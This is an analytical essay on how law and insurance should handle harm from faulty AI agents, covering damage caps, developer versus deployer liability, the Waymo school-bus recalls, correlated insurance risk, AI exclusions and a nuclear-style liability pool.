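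The ceiling also gives the firm less reason to admit its error. The Truth in Lending Act excuses a lender that tells customers about an error and corrects their accounts within 60 days of discovering it, provided nobody has sued or complained in writing first. If the travel firm had the same option, repaying its customers would cost $60 million. Keeping quiet would cost an expected $60 million without a ceiling, but only $20 million under the 4% ceiling.

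These are arguments against a low or fixed ceiling. A ceiling far above the right total leaves all the incentives in place and may still be far below $6 billion. But legislators have to choose the number before they know how many people a fault will affect.

### Caps that keep repetition costly

A cap can instead be a multiple of the total harm. If it were three times the harm, the travel firm could owe at most $180 million, which it could pay, and the right total of $120 million would be below the cap. Each further $10 loss would raise the cap by $30, so every cancellation would add to what the firm could owe. Such a cap allows the right total whenever the firm's chance of having to pay is at least one in three. If the chance were only 20%, the right total would be $300 million, and the cap would cut it to $180 million.

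Federal criminal law in the United States already has a similar limit. A judge may fine an offender up to twice the gain or twice the loss, whichever is greater, unless calculating the amount would complicate sentencing too much. As that exception suggests, the main weakness of such a limit is that someone has to measure the harm. The travel firm's logs and a survey of its customers would be enough to measure the harm it caused. The harm from fingerprint scans has no market price, so the legislature would have to set a value per person.

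A cap set at a multiple of the wrongdoer's gain is often easier to calculate but works less well for software. The travel firm saved $5 million by not making the fix, so a cap at three times its gain would be $15 million. The firm would expect to pay $7.5 million and would make the fix. But it saves the same $5 million however many bookings the agent cancels, so the cap stays at $15 million and further cancellations soon add nothing to what the firm owes. The method suits wrongs that bring in money each time, such as an overcharge.

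Another repair is to lift the cap for deliberate conduct. Under a 1976 convention, shipowners lose their limit on liability if they cause a loss intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it will probably happen. Applied to AI agents, this rule could reward ignorance, because a firm that doesn't test its agent or read its complaints is less likely to know about a fault. The law should therefore also lift the cap if the firm's own records would have revealed the problem to anyone who looked. In either case, the cap should be lifted only for acts that come after the firm knew of the fault or could have found it in its records. Otherwise, if the travel firm learned of the fault on day 20, it would lose the cap for all 6 million cancellations, and statutory damages of $1,000 each would again total $6 billion.

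A cap that resets after notice avoids most disputes over what the firm knew. The Truth in Lending Act has a limited version of this. A borrower normally gets one recovery for repeated failures to disclose on the same account, but can recover again if the lender still fails to disclose after an award. The reset comes late, since an award can take years.

The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows penalties to start earlier. The Commission's AI Office can charge a company it directly supervises up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day the company ignores an order to correct a breach. For a firm with a yearly turnover of $1 billion, that is about $137,000 a day. The booking agent would do $2 million of harm in the same day, so each further cancellation would cost the firm about 68 cents. The office can also impose a separate fine for ignoring the order, capped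 at 3% of turnover.

It would be better to have no ceiling for acts after notice and to charge the firm at least the full harm of each one. Once a regulator has identified a fault, the firm has little chance of escaping liability for continuing it, so the charge needs no large multiplier. Even at $10 per cancellation, the travel firm would owe $2 million for every day it delayed, and the $5 million fix would pay for itself in two and a half days. The notice should come from a regulator or a court and describe the fault, because a large firm receives thousands of complaints and many are mistaken. It should also allow a few days for repairs, unless the firm can simply switch the agent off.

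## Deciding who pays: the developer, the deployer or both

Few travel firms build their own AI models. If the firm in the booking example rents its model, the company that built it is the developer and the travel firm is the deployer. The law then has to decide which of them owes the $120 million. The answer affects deterrence because the two companies can prevent different things.

### Enterprise liability and its relatives

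Enterprise liability makes the business that runs or profits from an activity liable for the harm it causes, whichever person or machine did the act. The most familiar form is an employer's liability for its staff. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while on the job, the employer pays, however well it chose and trained the driver. The cyclist must still show that the driver did something wrong, and this requirement is hard to apply to an AI agent, which has no legal duties of its own. A court could ask whether the act would have been wrong if a human employee had done it. That test works for an act like cancelling a booking, but it works less well for a machine that makes mistakes no person would make and avoids many that people make daily, because it is unclear whether to compare the machine with a careful person or with a better machine.

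Under strict liability for defective products, a manufacturer pays for injuries that a defect causes, even if it took every care. American law is strictest about items that differ from their design, such as a bottle with a hairline crack. When the design is at fault, courts in most states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so its defects are usually design defects, unless a court treats a programming error as a departure from what the developer intended.

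In a negligence case, the court decides whether the firm took reasonable care. When the case involves an AI model, it helps to ask what the developer should have tested or changed before release. The answer is the same for all 6 million cancellations, so the court can weigh the burden of the fix against the total harm. It is also easier to certify a class when all the claimants rely on the same breach by the developer.

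### One driver for a whole fleet

Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations* explains that when nobody is driving, crash claims shift from the driver towards manufacturers, software developers and fleet operators. In 2017, the law professor Mark Geistfeld argued that this makes the legal questions easier, because the operating system is in effect a single driver for the whole fleet. He concluded that after a crash, a court should judge the system on the fleet's overall record, whatever the circumstances of that crash.

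Geistfeld proposed that a manufacturer meets its duty to program self-driving cars reasonably safely if testing before release shows that a fully functioning fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing what the car costs to insure. It would stay strictly liable for crashes caused by malfunctions, including programming errors.

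One finding about the driving system would replace thousands of disputes about individual cars. But a fleet might injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do and still mishandle one situation almost every time. The manufacturer's liability would then depend on whether the court calls the fault a malfunction or part of a design that is safe overall. A finding also covers only the software that the court examined, and the next update may change how the cars drive.

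### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, has had both problems. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an inquiry in October. Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. NHTSA was reasoning from one car to the whole fleet, as Geistfeld had suggested.

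*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA in December, traces the fault to a software release dated August 20. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, so the car drove on. The recall covered 3,067 cars, all owned by Waymo and all with the fault.

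Most of the known incidents happened in Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras and the school district's police mail a ticket to the registered owner of any vehicle that passes a bus illegally. By November 20, the district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, or 1.5 a week, according to its lawyers' letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place, and in one of those five a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours, and four days later an NHTSA official asked whether it had (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed the updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*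 (2025).

### What the tickets did and what the repair did

A ticket for illegally passing a school bus in Austin costs $300. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* counts 25 Waymo violations, so the tickets came to $7,500 at most. It calls the fine an effective deterrent for human drivers because only 1% of those ticketed offend again. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a district police official said that about 98% of people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket.

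Those figures don't show that the fine works. The district had issued more than 7,000 tickets. If 7,000 tickets were given at random to 700,000 drivers, about 99% of the people who got one would not get another, even if the fine changed nobody's behaviour. The 25 tickets also don't prove that Waymo's software is worse than a typical driver, since the fleet covers about as many miles nationwide as 8,000 ordinary motorists. A fair comparison would require counting how often Waymo's cars and human drivers meet a stopped bus.

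Still, $7,500 is too little to influence a company of Waymo's size. The tickets were more useful as evidence, because each came with video. But Waymo found the first known incident through its own monitoring and received no ticket for it. It decided on October 30 to send out a fix, after its engineers had noticed more cars passing buses and 13 days after the federal inquiry opened. Fear of the regulator and concern for its reputation and for children could all have contributed.

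The repair reached all 3,067 cars between November 5 and November 17, faster than any fine could change that many human drivers, but the violations continued. By mid-January 2026, Austin's count had risen from 19 to 24, about one for each school week since the November letter. That is slower than 1.5 a week, but with so few incidents the difference could be chance.

One reason for enterprise liability is that Waymo's cars could fail in more than one way. On January 12, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin, and it asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, reports that the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.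 A recall aimed at one software fault does not prevent a mistake by an assistant. Under enterprise liability, Waymo would be liable for both the assistant and the software, so a victim could recover damages without anyone having to work out which was to blame.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). But the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix, so the weekly rate could still have fallen. Outsiders can't check this because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has received no citations since March,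 though schools were closed for part of that time.

The duty to repair clearly did more than the tickets, but it needs a way to test whether the repair worked. A regulator could set a maximum rate of violations per stopped bus and, after a deadline, charge for each violation above it. The charge would have to reflect the danger to children and the number of cars, rather than the amount needed to deter a single driver.

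### California's notices to driverless cars

California police couldn't ticket a driverless car because state law tied traffic tickets to drivers. Since July 1, 2026, they have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notice carries no fine, according to the motoring site Wheelfront, and under the statute it creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*). Critics complained that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice, the trucking magazine Land Line reports.

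The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has a stronger power to restrict a fleet's size, speed or location, or the weather it drives in (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). On November 17, 2026, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, which affected five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The company had already recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis in June because their software could miss closed ramps and construction zones on freeways (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026).

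An order like this stops the dangerous behaviour at once, but it also stops every safe freeway trip, so a regulator will keep it for serious cases. After an ordinary violation, the manufacturer only has to deal with paperwork. California would give manufacturers better incentives if it also charged them for each notice.

California rightly sends its notices to the manufacturer, while Austin sends its tickets to the car's owner. The difference doesn't matter for Waymo, which develops, owns and operates its cars. But if a developer sold the same driving software to 1,000 taxi companies, Austin would ticket 1,000 owners who couldn't change the software, while California would notify the manufacturer, which might learn from the pattern that the software was at fault.

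### When a thousand firms use one model

The use of AI models more often resembles the second arrangement. Suppose 1,000 small travel firms rent the same faulty model and have 2,000 customers each. Each firm's customers lose $60,000, so its share of the $120 million is $120,000. The developer can still fix the model for $5 million. The firms can't fix it, but each could pay someone $40,000 to check every cancellation. The chance of having to pay is again one in two.

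| Who owes the $120 million | What the developer does | What each travel firm does | Total spent on prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The travel firms | Nothing | Buys the $40,000 check, to avoid an expected $60,000 | $40 million |
| The developer | Makes the $5 million fix, to avoid an expected $60 million | Nothing | $5 million |
| Half each | Makes the fix, to avoid an expected $30 million | Skips the check, because it expects to owe only $30,000 | $5 million |

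Making the travel firms liable prevents the harm, but at eight times the necessary cost. Each firm would save money by contributing $5,000 toward the developer's fix, but it would benefit from the fix even if it didn't contribute, so it has a reason to let the others pay. A single large customer, by contrast, could insist that the developer fix the model.

Deployers may also not know there is anything to fix. Suppose 1,000 travel firms with 2,000 customers each use the same AI system, and a fault affects one customer in 10,000. About 82% of the firms would see no case at all, and fewer than 2% would see more than one, so a firm that saw a case would usually take it for a fluke. Across all 2 million customers there would be about 200 cases, enough for the developer to notice a pattern if it heard about them. It often won't, because only the travel firm knows which bookings were valid, and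 the firm may forbid the developer to read its data. A law that makes the developer liable should therefore also require deployers to report faults to it.

Some precautions are available only to the deployer. The travel firm decides whether the agent may cancel a booking without asking the customer, how many bookings to give it, and whether anyone reads the complaints. If only the developer pays, the travel firm has little financial reason to make these decisions well.

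| | Developer alone | Deployer alone | Both jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can fix the fault | Can repair the model for everyone | Can limit or switch off its own agent | Each has a reason to do its part |
| Who knows how often it happens | Sees the pattern, if deployers report it | Sees only its own customers | Each has a reason to share what it knows |
| Who can pay | Often a large firm, but not always | Many are too small | One can cover for the other |

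Under joint liability, a customer can claim the whole loss from either firm, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive applies this rule to the maker of a product and the maker of a defective component. Joint liability spares the victim from proving which firm was to blame, and it makes each firm cover what the other cannot pay. A developer with only $8 million in assets would skip the $5 million fix, but travel firms that had to cover the remaining $112 million would still buy the check.

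Joint liability is the best of the three options if the firms' shares depend on which of them could have prevented the harm more cheaply. An equal split works in the example only because the fix is cheap. If the only precaution cost $40 million and only the developer could take it, a developer that expected to owe $30 million would skip it. The two firms must also owe $120 million in total, not $120 million each.

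Companies tend to take views on liability that favour their own position in the supply chain. NTIA, a US government agency, asked for comments on AI accountability, and its *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) quotes Anthropic's warning that holding developers solely responsible for all harms "could hinder progress in AI". Salesforce, which sells customizable AI tools to other businesses, argued that its customers decide how to use the tools and know the risk to the people affected. That is a good argument about customers' choices, but it doesn't apply to a fault already in the tool on delivery.

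### Negligence or strict liability for general-purpose models

A foundation model, trained on very broad data, can write software, advise patients or run a booking agent, so its developer can't foresee every use. In 2024, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a study by the research organisation RAND, examined how existing American law on negligence, product liability, public nuisance and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities might apply to such developers. It also considered whether an AI system is a product. Courts have since begun to address that question. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies and against Google, as the alleged maker of a component.

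The fullest defence of negligence is *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence is flexible enough for models with so many uses and takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model does $60 million of harm that nobody could have prevented for less than $80 million. The developer earns $50 million from the model, and everyone else gains $200 million. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm, so it would withdraw the model, and society would lose a net benefit of $190 million. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing, because preventing the harm would have cost more than the harm itself, and it would keep the model available.

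The main objection to putting liability on developers is also that it discourages general-purpose tools. The usual reply is that the developer can raise its price. If the $200 million goes to paying customers, charging them another $10 million would cover the gap. Moving liability to deployers wouldn't remove the cost either, because deployers who expect to pay for a model's faults will pay less for the model. But raising the price doesn't work when the people who benefit don't pay, as with a model that anyone can download free. The objection is therefore strong for openly released models and weak for a booking agent that travel firms rent.

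Strict liability has other advantages. The court needn't identify the precaution the developer should have taken, which is hard when the developer understands the model far better than any judge. The developer also has a reason to look for safer designs that no court would have thought to require, and to hold back uses that do more harm than good. Ramakrishnan cites two law professors who favour strict liability for advanced AI. Renee Henson would apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, to catastrophic harm from AI. Gabriel Weil would combine strict liability with punitive damages.

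Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law that would address part of this case. First, a jury could hear a case without further evidence of what the developer did wrong if the model clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance or did something closely analogous to a crime. Second, developers would owe a duty of care over financial and emotional losses where the model's behaviour resembles serious human wrongdoing. Cancelling a booking by mistake is not serious wrongdoing, so the second change probably wouldn't help the travel customers, who would still need a contract or a statute to recover their losses.

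Ramakrishnan also warns that liability of any kind discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed. The problem is probably worse under negligence, because a memo warning of a fault can prove that the developer was careless. Under strict liability the memo matters less, but it can still show that the model caused the harm.

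Strict liability seems better for faults in a paid service that does a defined job, because the price can include the cost of liability and the harm is easy to trace. Negligence seems better when a criminal misuses a general-purpose model, since the developer may have had no reasonable way to prevent the misuse.

### Contracts that move the cost

The developer and the deployer can agree to divide the cost between themselves, regardless of who is legally liable. They can do this through an indemnity, in which one firm promises to cover what the other has to pay. This agreement doesn't bind the victims, who can still sue whichever firm the law makes liable.

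Suppose the law makes the developer owe the full $120 million, but the developer's standard terms require each of the 1,000 travel firms to repay it $120,000. If all the firms can pay, the developer expects to lose nothing and doesn't make the fix. Each firm expects to lose $60,000, so it buys the $40,000 check. The contract has moved the loss from the developer, where the law put it, to the travel firms. A limit on the developer's liability has a similar effect when the law makes the travel firms pay. If the limit is a year's fees and a firm pays $3,000 a year, it can recover only $3,000 of its $120,000 from the developer.

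Well-informed travel firms would refuse such terms. The fix costs the developer $5,000 per customer, so each travel firm should be willing to pay $5,000 more for a model whose developer keeps the liability. Several large developers already accept some liability by promising to cover business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, which makes sense because the developer chose the training data. But a small travel firm can't easily judge how likely a hidden fault is, and usually has to accept the developer's terms or go without the model.

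The White House's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, which NTIA quotes, recommended legislation to stop software makers with market power from "fully disclaiming liability by contract". A similar rule for AI could void terms that make small deployers pay for faults in the model, while leaving large companies free to negotiate. The developer could still make a deployer pay for harm caused by the deployer's own choices, such as ignoring complaints. Even a valid indemnity is worth only what the firm behind it can pay. For example, a travel firm with $50,000 in assets can't repay $120,000.

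## Making sure the money is there: insurance, pools and payment in shares

Insurance can help with both sides of the judgment-proof problem. A travel firm that could never pay $120,000 in damages may still be able to pay a yearly premium, so its customers get their money. If the premium depends on how risky the firm's agent is, the firm also has a reason to make the agent safer. But insurers may refuse to sell the cover, because a fault in a widely used model is the kind of risk they avoid.

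### Many separate errors or one shared fault

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a given year. It should expect 100 claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will typically differ from that figure by about $1 million (the standard deviation). The insurer can charge each firm $1,000, hold another $3 million in reserve, and run short in fewer than one year in 500.

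Now suppose all 10,000 firms use one model, and the 1% is the chance that a fault in it hits them all. The expected total is still $10 million, but the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. To be sure of paying, it needs $990 million from investors on top of the premiums. If the investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer's yearly costs go up by $49.5 million. Each firm's premium rises to $5,950, nearly six times its expected loss, and few firms would pay that.

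Even a weak connection between the losses causes trouble. If *N* firms each have a chance *p* of losing *L*, and the correlation between any two firms' losses is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total is

*σ* = *L* × √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*))

A correlation of only 0.01 between firms' losses raises the standard deviation from $1 million to $10 million, which equals the expected loss. Signing up more firms also no longer reduces the risk per firm by much. When losses are independent, doubling the number of firms raises the standard deviation by only 41%. With a correlation of 0.01, doubling the number from 10,000 almost doubles it.

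An insurer can limit how many of its customers depend on one model, but three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own large losses, has the same weakness, because a reinsurer's other clients probably insure firms that use the same models. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that this reliance on a few providers was the clearest new problem for insurers.

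Ordinary software has already caused losses like this. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at thousands of organisations at once. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the worldwide cost at tens of billions of dollars.

### What an insurer counts as one occurrence

Liability policies usually set a deductible, which the policyholder pays first, and a limit on what the insurer pays. Both often apply to each "occurrence", so the insurer has to count occurrences much as a court counts violations. Suppose the travel firm owes its customers $60 million and has a policy with a $10,000 deductible and a $50 million limit per occurrence.

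| What counts as one occurrence | Number | Loss in each | Insurer pays | Firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault | 1 | $60 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| A day | 30 | $2 million | $59.7 million | $300,000 |
| A customer | 2 million | $30 | Nothing | $60 million |
| A cancellation | 6 million | $10 | Nothing | $60 million |

If the insurer counts by effect, no single loss reaches the deductible and the policy is worthless. If it counts by cause, the insurer pays most of the total. (An annual limit of $50 million, which many policies would add, would leave the firm paying $10 million in the second row too.)

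The two sides swap positions when each loss is large. If a different fault cost 1,000 people $100,000 each, an insurer would pay $50 million if the losses counted as one occurrence, or $90 million ($90,000 per person) if each counted separately.

Most American courts count causes when deciding how many occurrences a loss involves under an insurance policy. In a 1984 case, Michigan Chemical had mistakenly shipped a feed company a toxic flame retardant instead of a livestock supplement, and a federal appeals court counted the shipments, not the farmers who lost animals. But in 2007, when General Electric wanted to treat its failure to warn about asbestos as a single occurrence, New York's highest court treated each person's exposure as a separate one. The individual claims were therefore too small to reach the company's higher layers of insurance.

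Even a court that counts occurrences by cause could find several causes when an AI model is faulty: the training error, each release that contains it, or each decision to keep the agent running after complaints. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers specify which losses count as one occurrence. The travel firm's policy might group all losses from the same fault in the same model version. The policy would then be useful against small repeated harms, and the insurer would know the most it could owe.

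An insurer and its reinsurer also have to determine whether repeated losses count as one event or many. Suppose 1,000 travel firms each lose $60,000 to one faulty model, and their insurer pays $50,000 on each policy, or $50 million in total. If its reinsurance covers payouts above $20 million per event, the reinsurer owes $30 million if the losses count as one event, and nothing if each firm's loss counts separately.

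### Penalties that insurance won't cover

The law sometimes forbids insurers to cover a penalty. California bars them from covering a policyholder's wilful acts or the civil penalties that public prosecutors win under the state's unfair competition law. New York and some other states do not let a company insure against punitive damages for its own misconduct, while others allow it. Statutory damages are more often insurable. In 2013 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the $500 due for each unwanted fax under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act was not punitive, so public policy did not prevent an insurer from covering it.

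An insurer can also exclude a penalty that the law would let it cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes a new optional ISO exclusion for "multiple, exemplary or punitive damages". The word "multiple" means the exclusion could apply to damages under any law that multiplies the loss to account for the chance of escaping liability. If a statute required the travel firm to pay twice its customers' losses, an insurer using this form could argue that it owed only the first $60 million. A legislature that wants insurance to cover the full $120 million should set a fixed $20 per cancellation instead.

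The usual argument for these bans is that a penalty doesn't deter a company that has passed it to an insurer. This is right for deliberate wrongs, since a company could buy cover and then commit them. The argument is weaker for an accidental fault in a small firm's software, because without insurance the penalty may go unpaid. An insurer that knew about the fault in the travel firm's agent would charge at least $60 million to cover an even chance of owing $120 million. It would charge far less once the firm had made the $5 million fix, so the firm would make it.

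Insurers seldom know enough to tell careful firms from careless ones. If they charge both the same premium, an insured firm has little reason to spend money on prevention. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this lack of information as the most basic obstacle to insuring AI.

### Exclusions and new policies in 2025 and 2026

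Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover harm it causes even though the insurer never charged for that risk. Trout and colleagues think most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent" in this way. In January 2026, Verisk's ISO unit gave insurers three optional ways to remove this exposure from general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) includes Verisk's description of them.

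| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. The second form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes any such injury "arising out of" a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses". A chatbot that falsely calls a dentist a fraudster clearly fits this description. But almost any model gives a response, so an insurer could try to apply the definition to software that few people would call generative.

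None of the three forms makes much difference to the travel firm, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover purely financial losses such as cancelled bookings. The firm would need professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for that type of policy, among others. According to CSIS, it applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a firm could lose its cover because of a false accusation that it used AI.

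The number of insurers that will use these exclusions is still unclear. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators approved over 80% of requests. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. In July 2026 the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

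Brokers, who earn money by arranging cover, have argued against broad exclusions. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, head of the broker Marsh, warned in October that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Doyle said there had been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer added that it would be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of many losses. That is a good objection to wording such as "arising out of", since almost any claim involving a company that uses AI in every department could have some connection to AI.

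A few insurers now sell policies written for AI. Munich Re has offered one since 2018 that pays if a model performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla, which works with insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, covers up to $25 million per customer in losses from false or inaccurate output. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in cover and requires customers to meet a safety standard that outside testers check every quarter. Leung and colleagues warn that their map of this market relies mainly on insurers' public statements, and that the actual policies probably cover less.

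A limit of $50 million is less than half of what the travel firm should owe, but far more than each of the 1,000 small firms in the earlier example would need. However, Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers for now. A small firm could therefore buy a policy for its AI agent and still have no cover for a fault in the model it rents.

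Developers are underinsured too. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in insurance for new AI risks. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in *Bartz*. OpenAI's standard business terms also limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

Some of this may correct itself. CSIS reports that the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a dedicated AI insurance market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. But the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to develop, and the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price without doing much to improve their customers' security.

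Trout replies that even crude pricing helps. An insurer that can't judge how careful a firm is can still charge according to how much the firm uses AI, so a travel firm that gives its agent twice as many bookings pays a higher premium. This makes the firm pay for extra activity, which negligence law doesn't do if the firm has met the standard of care. But a premium based only on use doesn't reward the firm for making the $5 million fix.

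### The nuclear insurance pool

For losses too large for private insurers, CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The existing backstop for terrorism would not cover an accidental fault, and it expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it, as Hermann notes. Price-Anderson limits what nuclear operators owe after an accident, much as lending and privacy law cap damages, but it also makes the whole industry contribute to a pool.

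The table combines current figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Every operator, after the accident | Up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion |
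| Surcharge on the pool | Every operator | Up to 5% more, or $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | Not fixed |

Suppose an accident causes $2 billion of damage. The site's insurer pays the first $500 million, and the operators share the remaining $1.5 billion at about $15.8 million per reactor. Operators have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in one year, which protects their finances but can delay payments to victims. After a severe release of radiation, operators must give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

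The pool gives operators a reason to watch one another, because an accident at one plant costs them all money. It does less to make an operator careful with its own plant, because once the damage passes $500 million, the operator that caused the accident pays the same per reactor as the rest. Critical safety incidents at American plants fell more than tenfold, and Trout credits insurers with part of the drop, but federal inspectors were also at work, so the two effects are hard to separate.

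Critics call the limit a subsidy, because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. Suppose a reactor had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident costing $90 billion. The expected damage would be $900,000 a year, but the industry would owe only $16.3 billion if the accident happened, or an expected $163,000 a year. The subsidy would be the difference, $737,000 a year. If the chance were one in a million, the subsidy would be about $74,000 a year. Nobody knows such small probabilities precisely.

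Defenders reply that victims get a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has exceeded the first layer. That record supports the claim about compensation, but it doesn't rebut the objection about subsidy, which concerns accidents that haven't happened. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American liability limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

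Under the nuclear act, Congress would have to approve any payment to victims above the limit, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from. That is a weaker commitment than CSIS describes when it says the government backs both layers of the nuclear scheme. An AI scheme with a real federal guarantee would therefore go further than the nuclear one. CSIS cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

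The nuclear scheme would be hard to copy for AI. The nuclear regulator licenses every reactor and knows where each one is, while tens of thousands of businesses use AI models and nobody licenses them. A radiation leak is also easy to recognise, whereas a model's bad advice might do harm for months before anyone connected the cases. Insurers and governments could then argue for years about whether the cases count as one event, while the victims waited to be paid.

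The biggest difficulty may be who would be in the pool. Ninety-five reactors can share a loss because an accident at one leaves most of the others earning money. If three developers supply most of the AI market, each would owe around $5 billion toward a $15 billion loss, and a scandal at one could cut the revenue of all three. Requiring businesses that use AI to contribute would widen the pool, but many of them would be harmed by the same fault.

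Compulsory insurance, a simpler part of the nuclear scheme, would transfer well. If the law required the developer in the booking example to carry $120 million of insurance that covered faults in its model, the travel customers could get their money without any pool or federal guarantee. The insurer would also have a strong reason to test the model before selling the policy.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

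Some harms could be too large for any pool to cover. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and co-author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, has proposed charging developers for such risks before a catastrophe happens. When carelessness causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, the court would add punitive damages for the larger disaster that the same carelessness might have caused.

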